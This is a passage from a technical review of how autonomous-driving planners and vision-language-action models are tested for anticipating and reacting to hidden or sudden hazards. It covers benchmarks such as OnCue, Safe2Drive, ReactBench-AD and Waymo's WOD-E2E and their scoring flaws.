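The filter raised the share of Anticipatory tests from 9.9% to 35.7%, so it is useful for narrowing a search. The 62.5% figure is uncertain because it comes from 56 collisions by one planner, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 74%. Even at the lower end, a collision with a hidden person is poor evidence that the car failed to anticipate them.

### The planner that passed first

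Avoiding a collision can be just as misleading. Ma and colleagues tested each of 291 situations with reaction windows of one, two and three seconds, keeping the street, traffic and contact point the same. More time should help a planner that reacts, and it did help PDM-Closed, whose collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% at one second to 5.5% at three. LatentDriver's rate, however, rose from 66.0% to 82.0%.

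In 29 cyclist situations, LatentDriver avoided the cyclist with a one-second window but hit the same cyclist with a three-second window. When the cyclist was exposed in the one-second test, LatentDriver was typically about one second ahead of the reference car, so it could pass the contact point before the cyclist got there. In the 104 situations where it collided under both window lengths, it was typically only 0.15 seconds ahead.

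A one-second lead may be enough in the shorter test because the cyclist there moves faster. If she has four metres to cover between coming into view and reaching the contact point, then one second before contact she is still four metres away with a one-second window, but only 1.3 metres away with a three-second window. To avoid a collision, this distance must be greater than half the car's width plus half the bicycle's length, so a car passing at that moment clears the faster cyclist and hits the slower one.

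LatentDriver did sometimes respond properly. It braked hard in 25.9% of the one-second cyclist runs, and runs with hard braking rarely ended in a collision. But an evaluator who tested only the one-second window would have counted 29 runs as responses when the car had probably just arrived early. Detecting this requires testing several windows and recording when the car braked.

### Training on the safe manoeuvres

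The search for labels also produces many examples of a car getting out of dangerous situations, which are scarce in ordinary driving logs. Ma and colleagues used these manoeuvres for half of LatentDriver's additional training and recorded driving for the other half. For comparison, they trained another copy for the same number of steps on recorded driving alone.

| Measure | Recorded driving only | With OnCue's manoeuvres |
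|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the target | 78.4% | 23.7% |
| Successful safe responses | 6.5% | 37.8% |
| Runs that arrived late or never set off the target | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| At-fault contact with other road users | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| Distance in eight seconds without a target | 71.1 m | 58.4 m |

Before rounding, the collision rate fell by 54.8 percentage points, and the planner covered 12.7 metres less, or about 18%. To find out whether it had only learned to drive slowly, the researchers slowed the comparison copy until it covered the same distance. Slowing down produced 57% of the reduction. The slowed copy still collided 23.5 percentage points more often than the newly trained planner and rarely responded safely, so the new training had taught LatentDriver more than to drive slowly.

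The first three rows of the table come from the 484 Reactive tests, in which it is enough to respond after the hidden person comes into view. The improvement is therefore evidence that LatentDriver reacts better, but it doesn't show whether LatentDriver also got better at slowing before someone appeared.

The retrained planner also stopped more often in ordinary traffic. Ma and colleagues ran it on 148 encounters from the original recordings, with nobody inserted. It stopped in about 29 of them, while the comparison copy stopped in four. The rate of contact with the other road user rose from 3.4% to 23.4%. Most of the extra contacts came from vehicles behind, which followed their recorded paths and could not brake. When the researchers let those vehicles brake, the rate dropped to 4.1%. Real drivers can brake too, but not always in time, as when the tram ran into the automated bus in Gothenburg.

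The same limitation affects the main tests, where recorded cars cannot give way to a cyclist who was not in the original scene. In 124 of the 644 tests, the target touched another road user. Excluding these tests did not change the pattern for pedestrians and cyclists, but it left only six Anticipatory tests with vehicles, too few to support a conclusion.

### Safe2Drive's penalty for not slowing

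A simpler way to judge a collision is to check whether the car slowed down before it. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a set of 100 routes for the CARLA simulator. Of these, 75 go through roadworks, ten have pedestrians who cross unexpectedly, and 15 have hidden road users, such as a child behind a stationary bus. The set extends Bench2Drive, a widely used collection of short CARLA routes.

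The SafeDriving Score starts from Bench2Drive's usual score for a route and multiplies it by 0.8 for each collision in which the car did not slow down at all in the preceding 20 frames. A route score of 60 falls to 48 after one such collision and to about 38 after two. Further factors penalise hitting roadworks equipment and drifting out of the lane. The average over all routes is then multiplied by a comfort score between 0 and 1.

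Unlike a plain collision count, the penalty distinguishes a car that tried to stop from one that did nothing. OnCue's labels take into account whether braking could have worked, but the penalty does not. It can also penalise a car that anticipated the danger. A car that slows to 10 mph well before a row of parked vans, holds that speed and then hits a child who appears one metre ahead gets the same penalty as a car that stayed at 30 mph. A car that touches its brakes just before hitting the child at 29 mph gets no penalty.

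One of Sahu and colleagues' examples shows why the missing information matters. On a stormy night, a child ran across the road in front of cars driven by two learned systems, LEAD and SimLingo. The child was visible to LEAD for 1.2 seconds before its car hit her at 20.7 km/h (13 mph), and to SimLingo for 0.65 seconds before its car hit her at 35.9 km/h (22 mph).

If each car averaged roughly its contact speed over that time, LEAD had about 6.9 metres in which to stop and SimLingo had about 6.5. Assuming a dry road and a response time of 0.3 seconds, LEAD needed about 3.8 metres and SimLingo about 9.2. LEAD could probably have stopped in time if it had reacted well, even on a wet road, but SimLingo was already going too fast when the child appeared. LEAD braked on and off after she came into view, so it may well have avoided the penalty even though it had the better chance of stopping.

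On the 15 routes with hidden road users, LEAD collided on nine and SimLingo on six, a gap too small to rank them. Sahu and colleagues report that SimLingo succeeded on 12 of these routes (80%). At least three routes with a collision must therefore have counted as successes, and they do not explain why.

The braking penalty has little effect on the final scores, which are 11.85 out of 100 for LEAD and 15.27 for SimLingo. All the added penalties together lowered LEAD's average only from 39.95 to 36.88 and SimLingo's from 41.00 to 37.58. These averages were then multiplied by comfort scores of 0.321 and 0.406, which caused the rest of the drop. The low totals therefore mostly reflect jerky driving and poor results on the standard score, and are a poor measure of how often the cars failed to brake.

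### When anticipation is a memorised script

A planner may also slow down before a hazard appears because it has learned how the simulator works. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) found this in their own planner, PlanT 2.0, which learned to drive in CARLA by imitating a rule-based expert program. The planner scored 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, compared with the expert's 97.0.

The planner's input is a list of objects with their positions and, where relevant, speeds, so the researchers could move or delete an object and see how the planned path and speed changed. This is much harder with camera images, because every pixel the object affects has to change convincingly.

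In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the automated car. PlanT 2.0 planned to slow down before the parked car had moved. It receives no information about whether someone is at the wheel, a cue that might make a careful driver slow down. The scenario uses a distinctive arrangement of parked cars, and in the training recordings a car always pulled out of it. Because the planner predicts its own path two seconds ahead, it had learned to include the braking that always followed.

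Gerstenecker and colleagues then took one recorded moment and shifted the automated car closer to the parked one. Down to about six metres, the planned speed correctly fell as the gap shrank. Below six metres, the planned speed was 36 km/h (22 mph), as though the parked car were not there. In the training data, the parked car had always pulled out by then, so the planner had not been trained on cars that were still parked at that distance.

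Braking early can cause a collision in the simulator, because CARLA uses the approaching car's speed to set when the parked car pulls out. When PlanT 2.0, the planner driving the approaching car, brakes early, the parked car stays put for longer. The automated car creeps to within six metres, and the planner accelerates just as the parked car pulls out.

The same kind of test exposed other shortcuts. When the researchers moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the planner still steered as if the site were in the car's own lane. When they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, it planned a path straight through the sign. In other scenes, the car had to wait for oncoming traffic before passing an obstacle. When the researchers manually turned the car 10 to 15 degrees, the planner sped up, even though the oncoming cars were still there. The expert had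 turned to pass only when the road was clear, so the planner associated the car's angle with a clear road.

CARLA's scripts can discourage anticipation. Some simulated pedestrians stand still until the car is close enough, then step out. If a planner stops for one of them too early, neither the car nor the pedestrian moves. Gerstenecker and colleagues avoided this deadlock by leaving stationary pedestrians out of PlanT 2.0's input. As a result, the planner cannot slow for someone waiting at the kerb, which helps it finish the route in this simulator.

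A planner can reasonably rely on learned regularities, as human drivers do when they brake for a ball, provided the regularities also hold outside the place where it learned them. Most parked cars on a real street stay parked, whatever their arrangement. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that some of their findings may be specific to CARLA or to the expert program, and that systems using real sensors may behave differently.

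An evaluator can separate the two explanations by changing the scene in ways that should matter to a careful driver and in ways that should not:

| Change to the scene | Planner that anticipates | Planner that memorised the script |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrange the parked cars but keep the hiding place | Still slows | May no longer slow |
| Keep the arrangement but open up the view behind it | Has less reason to slow | May slow as before |
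| Delay the person's appearance | Stays slow until it can see that the way is clear | May speed up once the usual moment has passed |

OnCue already makes some of these changes. It puts new targets into recorded streets, so a planner that has not trained on its tests cannot have memorised when someone will appear. That protection is weaker for the retrained LatentDriver. Ma and colleagues ran it on 1,679 tests in which other programs generated the target's movement, and its collision rate was still 45.9 percentage points lower than the comparison copy's. But those tests kept OnCue's starting places and obstructions, so a planner that had learned where OnCue tends to hide people would also do well on them. A stricter check would use hiding places generated by a different program and leave many of them empty.

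## Hazards that driving models notice but do not brake for

OnCue gives each planner the positions of nearby road users, so it does not test how a model responds to a person it has to find in camera images. Theodoridis and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with ReactBench-AD. They drew a pedestrian or a car into real camera images, directly in the path of the vehicle being driven, and ran four VLAs and two world-action models on the edited images. Two of the VLAs usually wrote that the vehicle should slow down or stop for the pedestrian, but most of their plans still ended in a collision.

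### How ReactBench-AD measures a reaction

The scenes come from two datasets of recorded driving, 3,228 from NAVSIM and 1,045 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles. The car was travelling at 5 to 40 km/h (3 to 25 mph). For each scene, the program finds where the car's front bumper was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later in the recording. It puts a standing pedestrian or a stationary car at that point, or has a pedestrian walk in from the side and reach it at the same time as the recorded car. It draws the object into the camera views and the preceding frames, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow.

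Each model plans once from the original images and once from the edited ones, with the same random seed. Any difference between the two plans therefore comes from the object. Theodoridis and colleagues then score both plans in the scene that contains the object. The safety change is

ΔP = P(edited) − P(original)

P is the percentage of plans in which the car causes no collision for four seconds and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stays on the drivable surface. The original plan shows what would have happened if the model had ignored the object. Some original plans are safe anyway, for instance because the car was about to slow down for another reason, and the subtraction excludes these from the model's result.

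The contact-speed change is the difference in the car's speed at impact between the two plans in a pair, calculated only for pairs in which both plans collide. The invariance rate is the percentage of pairs whose plans differ by less than a set distance on average, so a high rate means the model hardly responds.

Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h (19 mph) and the program places a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, at 16.7 metres. The original plan holds that speed and hits her. The plan from the edited images brakes steadily at 1 m/s² and hits her at 21.6 km/h. Both plans are unsafe, so the pair adds nothing to ΔP, even though braking lowers the impact speed by 8.4 km/h. The plans are about 3.2 metres apart on average, far more than the largest invariance threshold of half a metre. Braking at 2.1 m/s² would have stopped the car just in time, and the pair would have raised ΔP.

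A car that starts braking immediately needs a deceleration of v/(2τ) to stop for a stationary object, where v is its speed and τ is the time until it would reach the object at that speed. A car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 2.8 m/s² if it is two seconds away, but at half a second any car above about 29 km/h needs more than 8 m/s². Excluding the collisions that no braking could have prevented changed ΔP by at most 0.2 percentage points.

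### Results for the six models

The table gives the safety change in percentage points with two seconds to go, the easiest condition for most of the models.

| Model | Type | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | VLA | PhysicalAI | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | VLA | PhysicalAI | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
| AutoVLA | VLA | NAVSIM | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
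| ReCogDrive | VLA | NAVSIM | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM | World-action | NAVSIM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| SimWAM | World-action | NAVSIM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

The best result for pedestrians came from Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. When the car was one second away, 95% were unsafe, although a car at 20 km/h could have stopped by braking at 2.8 m/s².

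The two Alpamayo models from NVIDIA also did much better than the others on the NAVSIM scenes, where they had fewer cameras than in training. The other four models lowered the contact speed by less than 2 km/h in every condition. When a crossing pedestrian appeared, 34.9% of AutoVLA's plans moved by less than five centimetres on average. That figure rose to 61.4% with the camera views described in AutoVLA's paper instead of those in its released code.

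The inserted objects are not fully photorealistic, which may have kept the models from recognising them, but a standard object detector found 99.3% of those visible in the front camera. Theodoridis and colleagues also used 308 unedited images of a real, nearly stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the speed and past movement reported to the model so that its own car seemed to be approaching the vehicle. They tested only the three models that receive a single frame, because a series of frames would have shown that the car was hardly moving. At 1.5 seconds before the apparent collision, at most 1% of the plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² would have prevented it. Unrealistic rendering therefore does not explain why these three models failed.

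### Erasing pedestrians from real images

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the opposite edit in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, with a similar result. They erased real pedestrians from camera images and checked how the plans of six released models changed. In 246 scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path, the recorded car was mostly standing still, so the researchers also told the models that it was moving at 4 or 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of her. Seeing her moved the plan by at least half a metre and took the car at least half a metre further from her, both on average, in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

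Some models received several frames from a stationary car, which contradicted the speed they were given. The half-metre threshold also excludes small responses. But the median plan gained at most three centimetres of clearance, so a lower threshold would not have revealed much avoidance.

Darkening the images to resemble night changed every model's plan more than erasing the pedestrian did. Three of the models planned to drive between 12% and 37% faster in the darkened images, although a careful driver might slow down in the dark.

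A model can also look safe without responding to anyone. One of the six, DiffusionDrive, planned to travel only half as far as the human driver, so it seldom reached the pedestrian. The benchmark's usual score did not identify the models that handled pedestrians well. AutoVLA ranked first across all 783 Singapore scenes but fifth in the 246 with a pedestrian nearby.

*ExceptionDrive* (2026) inserts hazards into real images across 21 tasks and also finds that planners often leave too little clearance.

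### When the written reason and the plan disagree

The Alpamayo models write a short reason before they produce a path. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian into a scene, the reason usually changed to an instruction to slow down, yield or stop that mentioned the pedestrian. Most of the plans still included too little braking.

The difference between the two Alpamayo models suggests that the fault lies in how they plan after noticing a hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's written reasons described the pedestrian as standing in the lane in 60% of cases, and Alpamayo 2's did so in 56%. But in the last half-second of the plan, Alpamayo 1.5's speed was 13.0 km/h lower than in its original plan, and Alpamayo 2's was only 7.7 km/h lower. The models also misjudged inserted cars. Only 33% of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons and 24% of Alpamayo 2's described the car as stationary, and Alpamayo 1.5's most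 common reason was to keep a distance from it.

Theodoridis and colleagues swapped the written reasons between the paired scenes to test whether they affect the plan. A model might receive images of an empty road with a reason to yield to a pedestrian, or images of the pedestrian with the reason written for the empty road. Showing the pedestrian or car in the images improved safety more than mentioning it in the reason. But when the object was in view, the matching reason produced safer plans than the empty-road reason, so the text had some influence.

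The models' weak response to correct text is more worrying than their weak response to false warnings, because a planner should not brake for every sentence that its images contradict. In a test with fixed sentences, the researchers replaced the reason with an order to stop immediately for the object in view. This raised the share of Alpamayo 1.5's plans without a collision by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, but more than half still collided. For Alpamayo 2, none of the fixed sentences changed the share by more than 2.6 points.

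In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves a model's plan from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at the plan. In one scene, where a cyclist had fallen in the road, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down. Another model wrote that it should slow down but then sped up.

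Researchers tried to make a driving model's outputs more consistent by training a second model to detect contradictions between the image, the steps of the written reason and the path. They used its verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning. In about 20,000 German scenes, 61.4% of the resulting model's outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for following the human driver's path. Its path error was about 4% higher.

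Foutter and colleagues also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and oncoming vehicles to 66 scenes. Their model gave a suitable reason and a matching plan in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6% (about three). These counts are far too small to show that the training helped. Alpamayo 1.5 gave a suitable reason in only 16.9% of cases, so its success at naming pedestrians in ReactBench-AD may not extend to more unusual hazards.

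A model's written reason may match its plan without having caused it, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests this by changing the meaning of the written reason. In a separate test, it removes the relevant object from the image and checks whether the reason and the path change together.

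### Why past speed outweighs the hazard

A model that drives into an obstacle may have failed to detect it, may be unable to plan a stop, or may have detected it but changed its plan too little. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested which of these explanations applies to Alpamayo 1.5, using pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane. At the first group of locations, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle.

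The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of the images. The classifier separated scenes with an obstacle from empty ones with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The representation therefore contained information about the obstacle, although this does not prove that the model used it. In most of the plans made eight metres from the obstacle, the car did brake almost to a stop, but too late to avoid it.

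The car's recent movement affected the planned speed most. In 120 recordings of unusual events, removing that history shifted the plan along the road about 12 times as far as blanking out the cameras did. A large effect is expected, because any planner needs to know how fast the car is going. But if images of the road hardly change how far the car plans to travel, an obstacle in those images will not change it much either. Cercola and colleagues also tested a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead, turning it so that it sat sideways across the lane. The share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, while the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

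Training on ordinary driving recordings encourages this reliance on past speed. A car's speed over the last second or two usually predicts its speed over the next few. Human drivers also anticipate well and seldom approach a stationary obstacle fast enough to need hard braking at the last moment, so a model has few examples of late braking to learn from. Under a strict definition, nuScenes, a widely used dataset, has only a handful of frames in which a moving car is still approaching such an obstacle at speed.

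### Better benchmark scores but weaker reactions

More training on ordinary driving can make the problem worse. Theodoridis and colleagues compared versions of ReCogDrive and SimWAM saved after successive stages of training. The ordinary driving score in the table is the NAVSIM score, which runs to 100 and rewards progress and comfort as well as safety. The other columns show ΔP in percentage points with two seconds to go, for cars travelling below 20 km/h.

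| Model and latest training stage | Ordinary driving score | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, driving tasks for its image-and-text model | 84.1 | +2.38 | +4.99 | +10.39 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation learning | 86.5 | +0.85 | +1.36 | +4.88 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning | 90.8 | +0.51 | +0.62 | +3.29 |
| SimWAM, imitation learning | 90.3 | +0.45 | +2.10 | +6.13 |
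| SimWAM, reinforcement learning | 91.9 | +0.40 | +1.25 | +4.14 |

The ordinary score rose at every stage while the reactions weakened. The largest drop is hard to interpret because ReCogDrive also gained a new action component, which produces the path, between its first two stages. All the reactions were weak to begin with, and the differences for crossing pedestrians are small. Still, the pattern is plausible, because if the training scenes hardly ever require emergency braking, a model can lose that ability without its score falling.

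### Teaching a model to brake

Adding edited hazards to the reinforcement learning might seem the obvious remedy. ReCogDrive's version of this training generates a group of candidate plans for each scene and gives each plan a weight of

A = (r − r̄)/s

Here r is the plan's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes plans with a positive A more likely. But if every candidate drives into the pedestrian and earns the same reward, no plan has a positive A, so training reinforces none of them.

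Theodoridis and colleagues checked how often this would happen in 300 edited scenes. With eight candidates per group, the number ReCogDrive normally uses, the rewards differed in 12.7% of the groups, and only 0.3% contained a safe plan with an above-average reward. With 32 candidates, the figures were 26.3% and 1.3%. For stationary cars, the candidates in every group earned identical rewards, so training would have taught the model nothing about them.

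The researchers therefore constructed the right answers themselves. They kept the path that the human driver had followed but changed the speed along it, so that the car would stop one metre before the object. If Δs is the distance to that stopping point and v₀ the starting speed, the deceleration is

a = min(v₀²/(2Δs), 8 m/s²)

For the car travelling at 30 km/h towards a pedestrian 16.7 metres away, this gives about 2.2 m/s².

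The researchers drew 11,742 hazards into scenes from NAVSIM's training data. They also made an equal number of harmless examples, in which the object stood or moved about four metres to the side and the correct plan was to drive as the human driver had. Without these, the model might have learned to brake whenever an image looked edited. The remaining third of the training examples were unedited scenes. Training took only 276 steps and changed ReCogDrive's action component but not its image-and-text model.

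| Test, averaged over the four times to impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety change, inserted pedestrians and cars | +0.5 points | +41.4 points |
| Safety change, inserted animals | +0.1 points | +28.1 points |
| Safe plans, real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Average contact speed, real stationary vehicles | 21.4 km/h | 14.3 km/h |
| Ordinary driving score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The animals included a camel and a sheep, and the training data contained no animals. The images of real vehicles were unedited, so the model cannot simply have learned to detect drawn objects. The result with real vehicles is also better than it looks. Every vehicle was at least five metres away, so half a second before a collision the car would have needed to brake at 10 m/s² or more. Braking could therefore have prevented a collision in at most about 75% of cases.

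Such brief training of the action component was enough, so the unchanged image-and-text model probably already represented whether the path was blocked. Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish rare situations, which vary without limit, from the few manoeuvres they require. Developers can show a model many examples of emergency braking, even though they can't show it every object that might block a road.

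Retraining did little harm to ordinary driving. In the original scenes, the retrained model planned to cover at least 20% less distance in only 0.9% of cases. LatentDriver, by contrast, stopped noticeably more often in ordinary traffic after retraining on OnCue's manoeuvres. However, Theodoridis and colleagues retrained the version of ReCogDrive from before reinforcement learning, which scores well below the final version in ordinary driving. They did not report whether later reinforcement learning would weaken the new braking again.

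Cercola and colleagues showed that Alpamayo 1.5 can produce plans that stop, without any retraining. Their method repeatedly adjusts the path as the model generates it, so that it stops short of the obstacle. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that ran into it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining failures were at eight metres, where a large vehicle left no room to stop.

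A car on the road would have to estimate the obstacle's position itself. Using estimates drawn from the model's internal data, the method cut the share from 65.0% to 11.7% at new CARLA locations. It did not transfer to images from another simulator. Even after refitting to those images, it still did not reliably distinguish stopped cars from moving ones ahead, and a car that braked for both would be unusable in traffic.

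### What an open-loop test of reaction leaves out

ReactBench-AD is open-loop and scores a single plan. On the road, the model would plan again a fraction of a second later and might then brake harder. The edited frames also show a car that has kept its speed while a pedestrian stood in view. This hardly matters for the PhysicalAI scenes, where the frames cover only 0.3 seconds, but AutoVLA's frames cover 1.5 seconds, so a better driver might already have slowed down.

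Replanning alone did not fix the fault, at least in Alpamayo 1.5. Cercola and colleagues tested the model in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. They put a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes and let the model plan repeatedly as it approached. Frontal collisions rose to about four runs in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid the vehicle. The simulation was already difficult for the model, which had frontal collisions in about one run in four without the obstacle. In a cleaner test, a car already in the recording stopped ahead. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid this car, it slowed by about 2 m/s on average but hit the car in 13. It hit none when the car kept moving. The researchers' method prevented all 13 collisions when given the car's exact position.

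These studies test published models, not robotaxi companies' software. A deployed car may also have separate emergency braking, as the Volvo in Tempe did before Uber switched it off. Waymo says its robotaxi in Santa Monica braked hard as soon as the girl began to emerge, so these results are not evidence that it shared the models' fault.

ReactBench-AD measures only reaction, because the object is already visible and the recording fixes the car's speed. Anticipation cannot make up for a weak reaction. Suppose a car slows from 30 mph to 20 mph because a ball has rolled into the road, and a child then appears 14 metres ahead. If the car brakes immediately but at only 1 m/s², it will still hit the child at about 16 mph.

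Training a model to react could also make it less cautious. In the harmless examples used to train ReCogDrive, a pedestrian stands or walks about four metres to the side, and the speed treated as correct is the speed a human drove when nobody was there. A careful driver might have slowed for that pedestrian, so the model may have learned to pass people at the roadside without slowing. Theodoridis and colleagues did not test this.

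*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scores the two abilities separately in scenes where a pedestrian emerges from behind a vehicle. One score measures how much the car slows before the pedestrian is visible, and the other measures how much more it brakes afterwards. Running both versions of ReCogDrive through such a test would show whether the retraining had improved its braking but made it less cautious.

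## Collections of rare real scenes and how plans are scored on them

Inserted pedestrians and simulated cyclists let an evaluator control the hazard, but someone has to think of each hazard first. A company with a large fleet can instead search its recordings for rare events that happened on real roads. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a collection, released by Waymo in 2025, with 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, but these figures come to about 22. A model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent movement and a simple route instruction such as "go left", and plans the next five seconds.

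### How Waymo found the scenes

Waymo's software had already labelled the objects, lanes and movements in its driving logs, so the researchers could search the logs with written rules. They also used Google's Gemini model to look for unusual objects. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, the search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of those miles, or roughly 0.03% of the original total.

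This is the combined share of distance for all kinds of rare scene. At 25 mph, a 20-second scene covers about 0.14 miles, so a car would meet a rare scene of some kind roughly every 450 miles. Any single kind, such as an officer directing traffic, would be much rarer.

The scenes fall into 11 categories. For pedestrians, the search looked for people hidden by weather or an obstruction as they crossed, people whose unexpected behaviour forced the car to avoid them, and people who did something unsafe because the car was automated. The construction category includes uniformed people directing traffic. For cyclists, the search looked for riders losing control and groups of riders. The cyclist rules do not mention hidden riders, but a case like the San Francisco collision could fall under the intersection category, which includes complex encounters at stop signs.

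### Why distance from the recorded path misleads

The usual open-loop measure is the average distance between the planned path and the one the car drove. This measure can score a collision better than a plan that avoids the obstacle. Suppose a box lies in the lane and the recorded car passed 1.5 metres to its left. A plan that passes 1.5 metres to the right is three metres from the recorded path at that point, while a plan that drives straight into the box is only 1.5 metres from it.

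Checking for collisions would catch this plan, but it requires the position of everything the car might hit. Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds, which is hard to label. Scores based on such checks also usually penalise a car for leaving the road, even when it does so to avoid a crash.

### The Rater Feedback Score

Waymo's alternative compares each plan with several paths that people have judged:

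1. Reviewers choose the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible. They are told to pick one in which the recorded car has already begun to respond.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths, and the researchers narrow them down to a small, varied set. Reviewers select three, at least one of which must be a good response.
3. Each path starts with 10 points. Reviewers deduct two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when several faults combine.
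4. A program draws a rectangle around each path's position after three and five seconds. For a car travelling at about 25 mph or more, the rectangle extends 4 metres forwards and backwards and 1 metre to each side at three seconds. At five seconds, the distances are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. They shrink to half that for very slow cars.
5. A plan inside the rectangle receives the path's full rating. Outside it, the rating falls quickly.
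6. The program takes the best result from the three paths at each time, averages the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

The rating outside the rectangle is

s·0.1^(m − 1)

Here s is the reviewers' rating, and m is the plan's forward or sideways error divided by the tolerance for that direction, whichever result is larger. A plan whose error is twice the tolerance therefore keeps only a tenth of the rating.

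For example, a car is travelling at 25 mph towards a line of parked vehicles with children nearby. Suppose reviewers gave 10 to slowing at 1 m/s², 8 to stopping at 4 m/s², and 6 to keeping the same speed. Five other plans would score as follows:

| Plan | At 3 s | At 5 s | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow at 1 m/s² from the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep speed for two seconds, then slow at 2 m/s² | 10 | 10 | 10 |
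| Keep speed throughout | 7.5 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Slow at 2 m/s² from the start | 7.5 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Turn into a side street | Near 0 | Near 0 | 4 |

The plan that waits two seconds is 3.5 metres ahead of the best path at both times. That is within the tolerance, so it gets full marks. But if a child runs out ten metres ahead after two seconds, a car that slowed from the start is doing about 20 mph and stops in eight metres, assuming a 0.3-second response and braking at 8 m/s². A car that waited is still doing 25 mph and hits the child at about 10 mph.

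The fourth plan brakes more firmly but scores lower than the plan that ignores the children, because it falls between two approved responses. Xu and colleagues show a real example in which a model loses points for planning to drive much more slowly near a cyclist than the best path does. The score therefore depends on whether reviewers rated a similarly cautious path. The floor also means that a harmless turn into a side street and a plan that hits someone both get 4 points if they are far from the rated paths.

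### The check against simulation and the leaderboard

The supplement to *WOD-E2E*, published in 2026, checks the Rater Feedback Score in Waymax, Waymo's driving simulator. The researchers made the car follow rated paths while the other road users reacted to it, then scored the results for collisions, progress and staying on the road. The Rater Feedback Score picked the same best path as the simulation in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for distance from the recorded path.

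This is good evidence that the reviewers' judgements are more useful than distance alone. It is weaker evidence about the scores of new plans, because the simulated car followed the rated paths and could not replan. The supplement doesn't give the number of scenes or a separate result for hidden pedestrians.

Waymo ranks models by their average score over the 11 categories. Among the 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, Poutine scored highest (7.99), followed by UniPlan (7.78), HMVLM (7.74), DiffusionLTF (7.72), AutoVLA (7.56) and Swin-Trajectory (7.54). Newer models may have scored higher since then. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the leaderboards remain open, although there are no formal contests in 2026.

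Across 19 entries, the Rater Feedback Score was only mildly related to distance from the recorded path. WayNet had one of the smallest average distances but scored much lower than most other models. Poutine used the score as its reward in reinforcement learning, so part of its lead may come from training on it.

Models that behave very differently can also have the same average of about 8. One could score 8 in every scene, while another could score 10 in two-thirds of the scenes and the minimum of 4 in the rest. AutoVLA finished less than half a point behind Poutine, yet a version of it hardly reacted to the pedestrians in ReactBench-AD. The two versions of AutoVLA had different training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

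### Expert reasons in KITScenes LongTail

None of these scores shows why a plan slows down, but KITScenes LongTail, a collection from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and its partners, adds written reasons. Wagner, Taş and colleagues present it in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026). It contains one thousand nine-second scenes recorded in and around German cities over two years, including accidents, road closures, roadworks, heavy rain, snow and overtaking at over 100 km/h (62 mph). Some scenes are rare only in comparison with other datasets. Night driving, for example, counts as rare because about 88% of the scenes in nuScenes were recorded by day.

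Researchers from Spain, China and Germany answered five questions about the driving, in English, Spanish or Chinese. They described what they noticed, then explained the car's speed and steering over the next three seconds and the two after that. The first answer could add information missing from a driving log, such as that the driver had noticed a school.

The questions about speed are less suited to anticipation. A program writes them from the recorded path, and in town it treats any average change in speed of up to 0.6 m/s² as keeping the same speed. A driver who eases from 30 to 25 mph over five seconds slows at about 0.45 m/s², so the expert would have to explain why the car is maintaining its speed, when the useful question is why it is slowing.

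Wagner and colleagues used the scenes to test whether ten models' plans follow their reasoning. They compared the speed and steering actions in each model's text with those in its plan, for both periods. All four actions matched in 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model. This test is strict, since a model that matched each action independently 84% of the time would match all four in only half the scenes. Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of individual actions but all four in only 14% of scenes.

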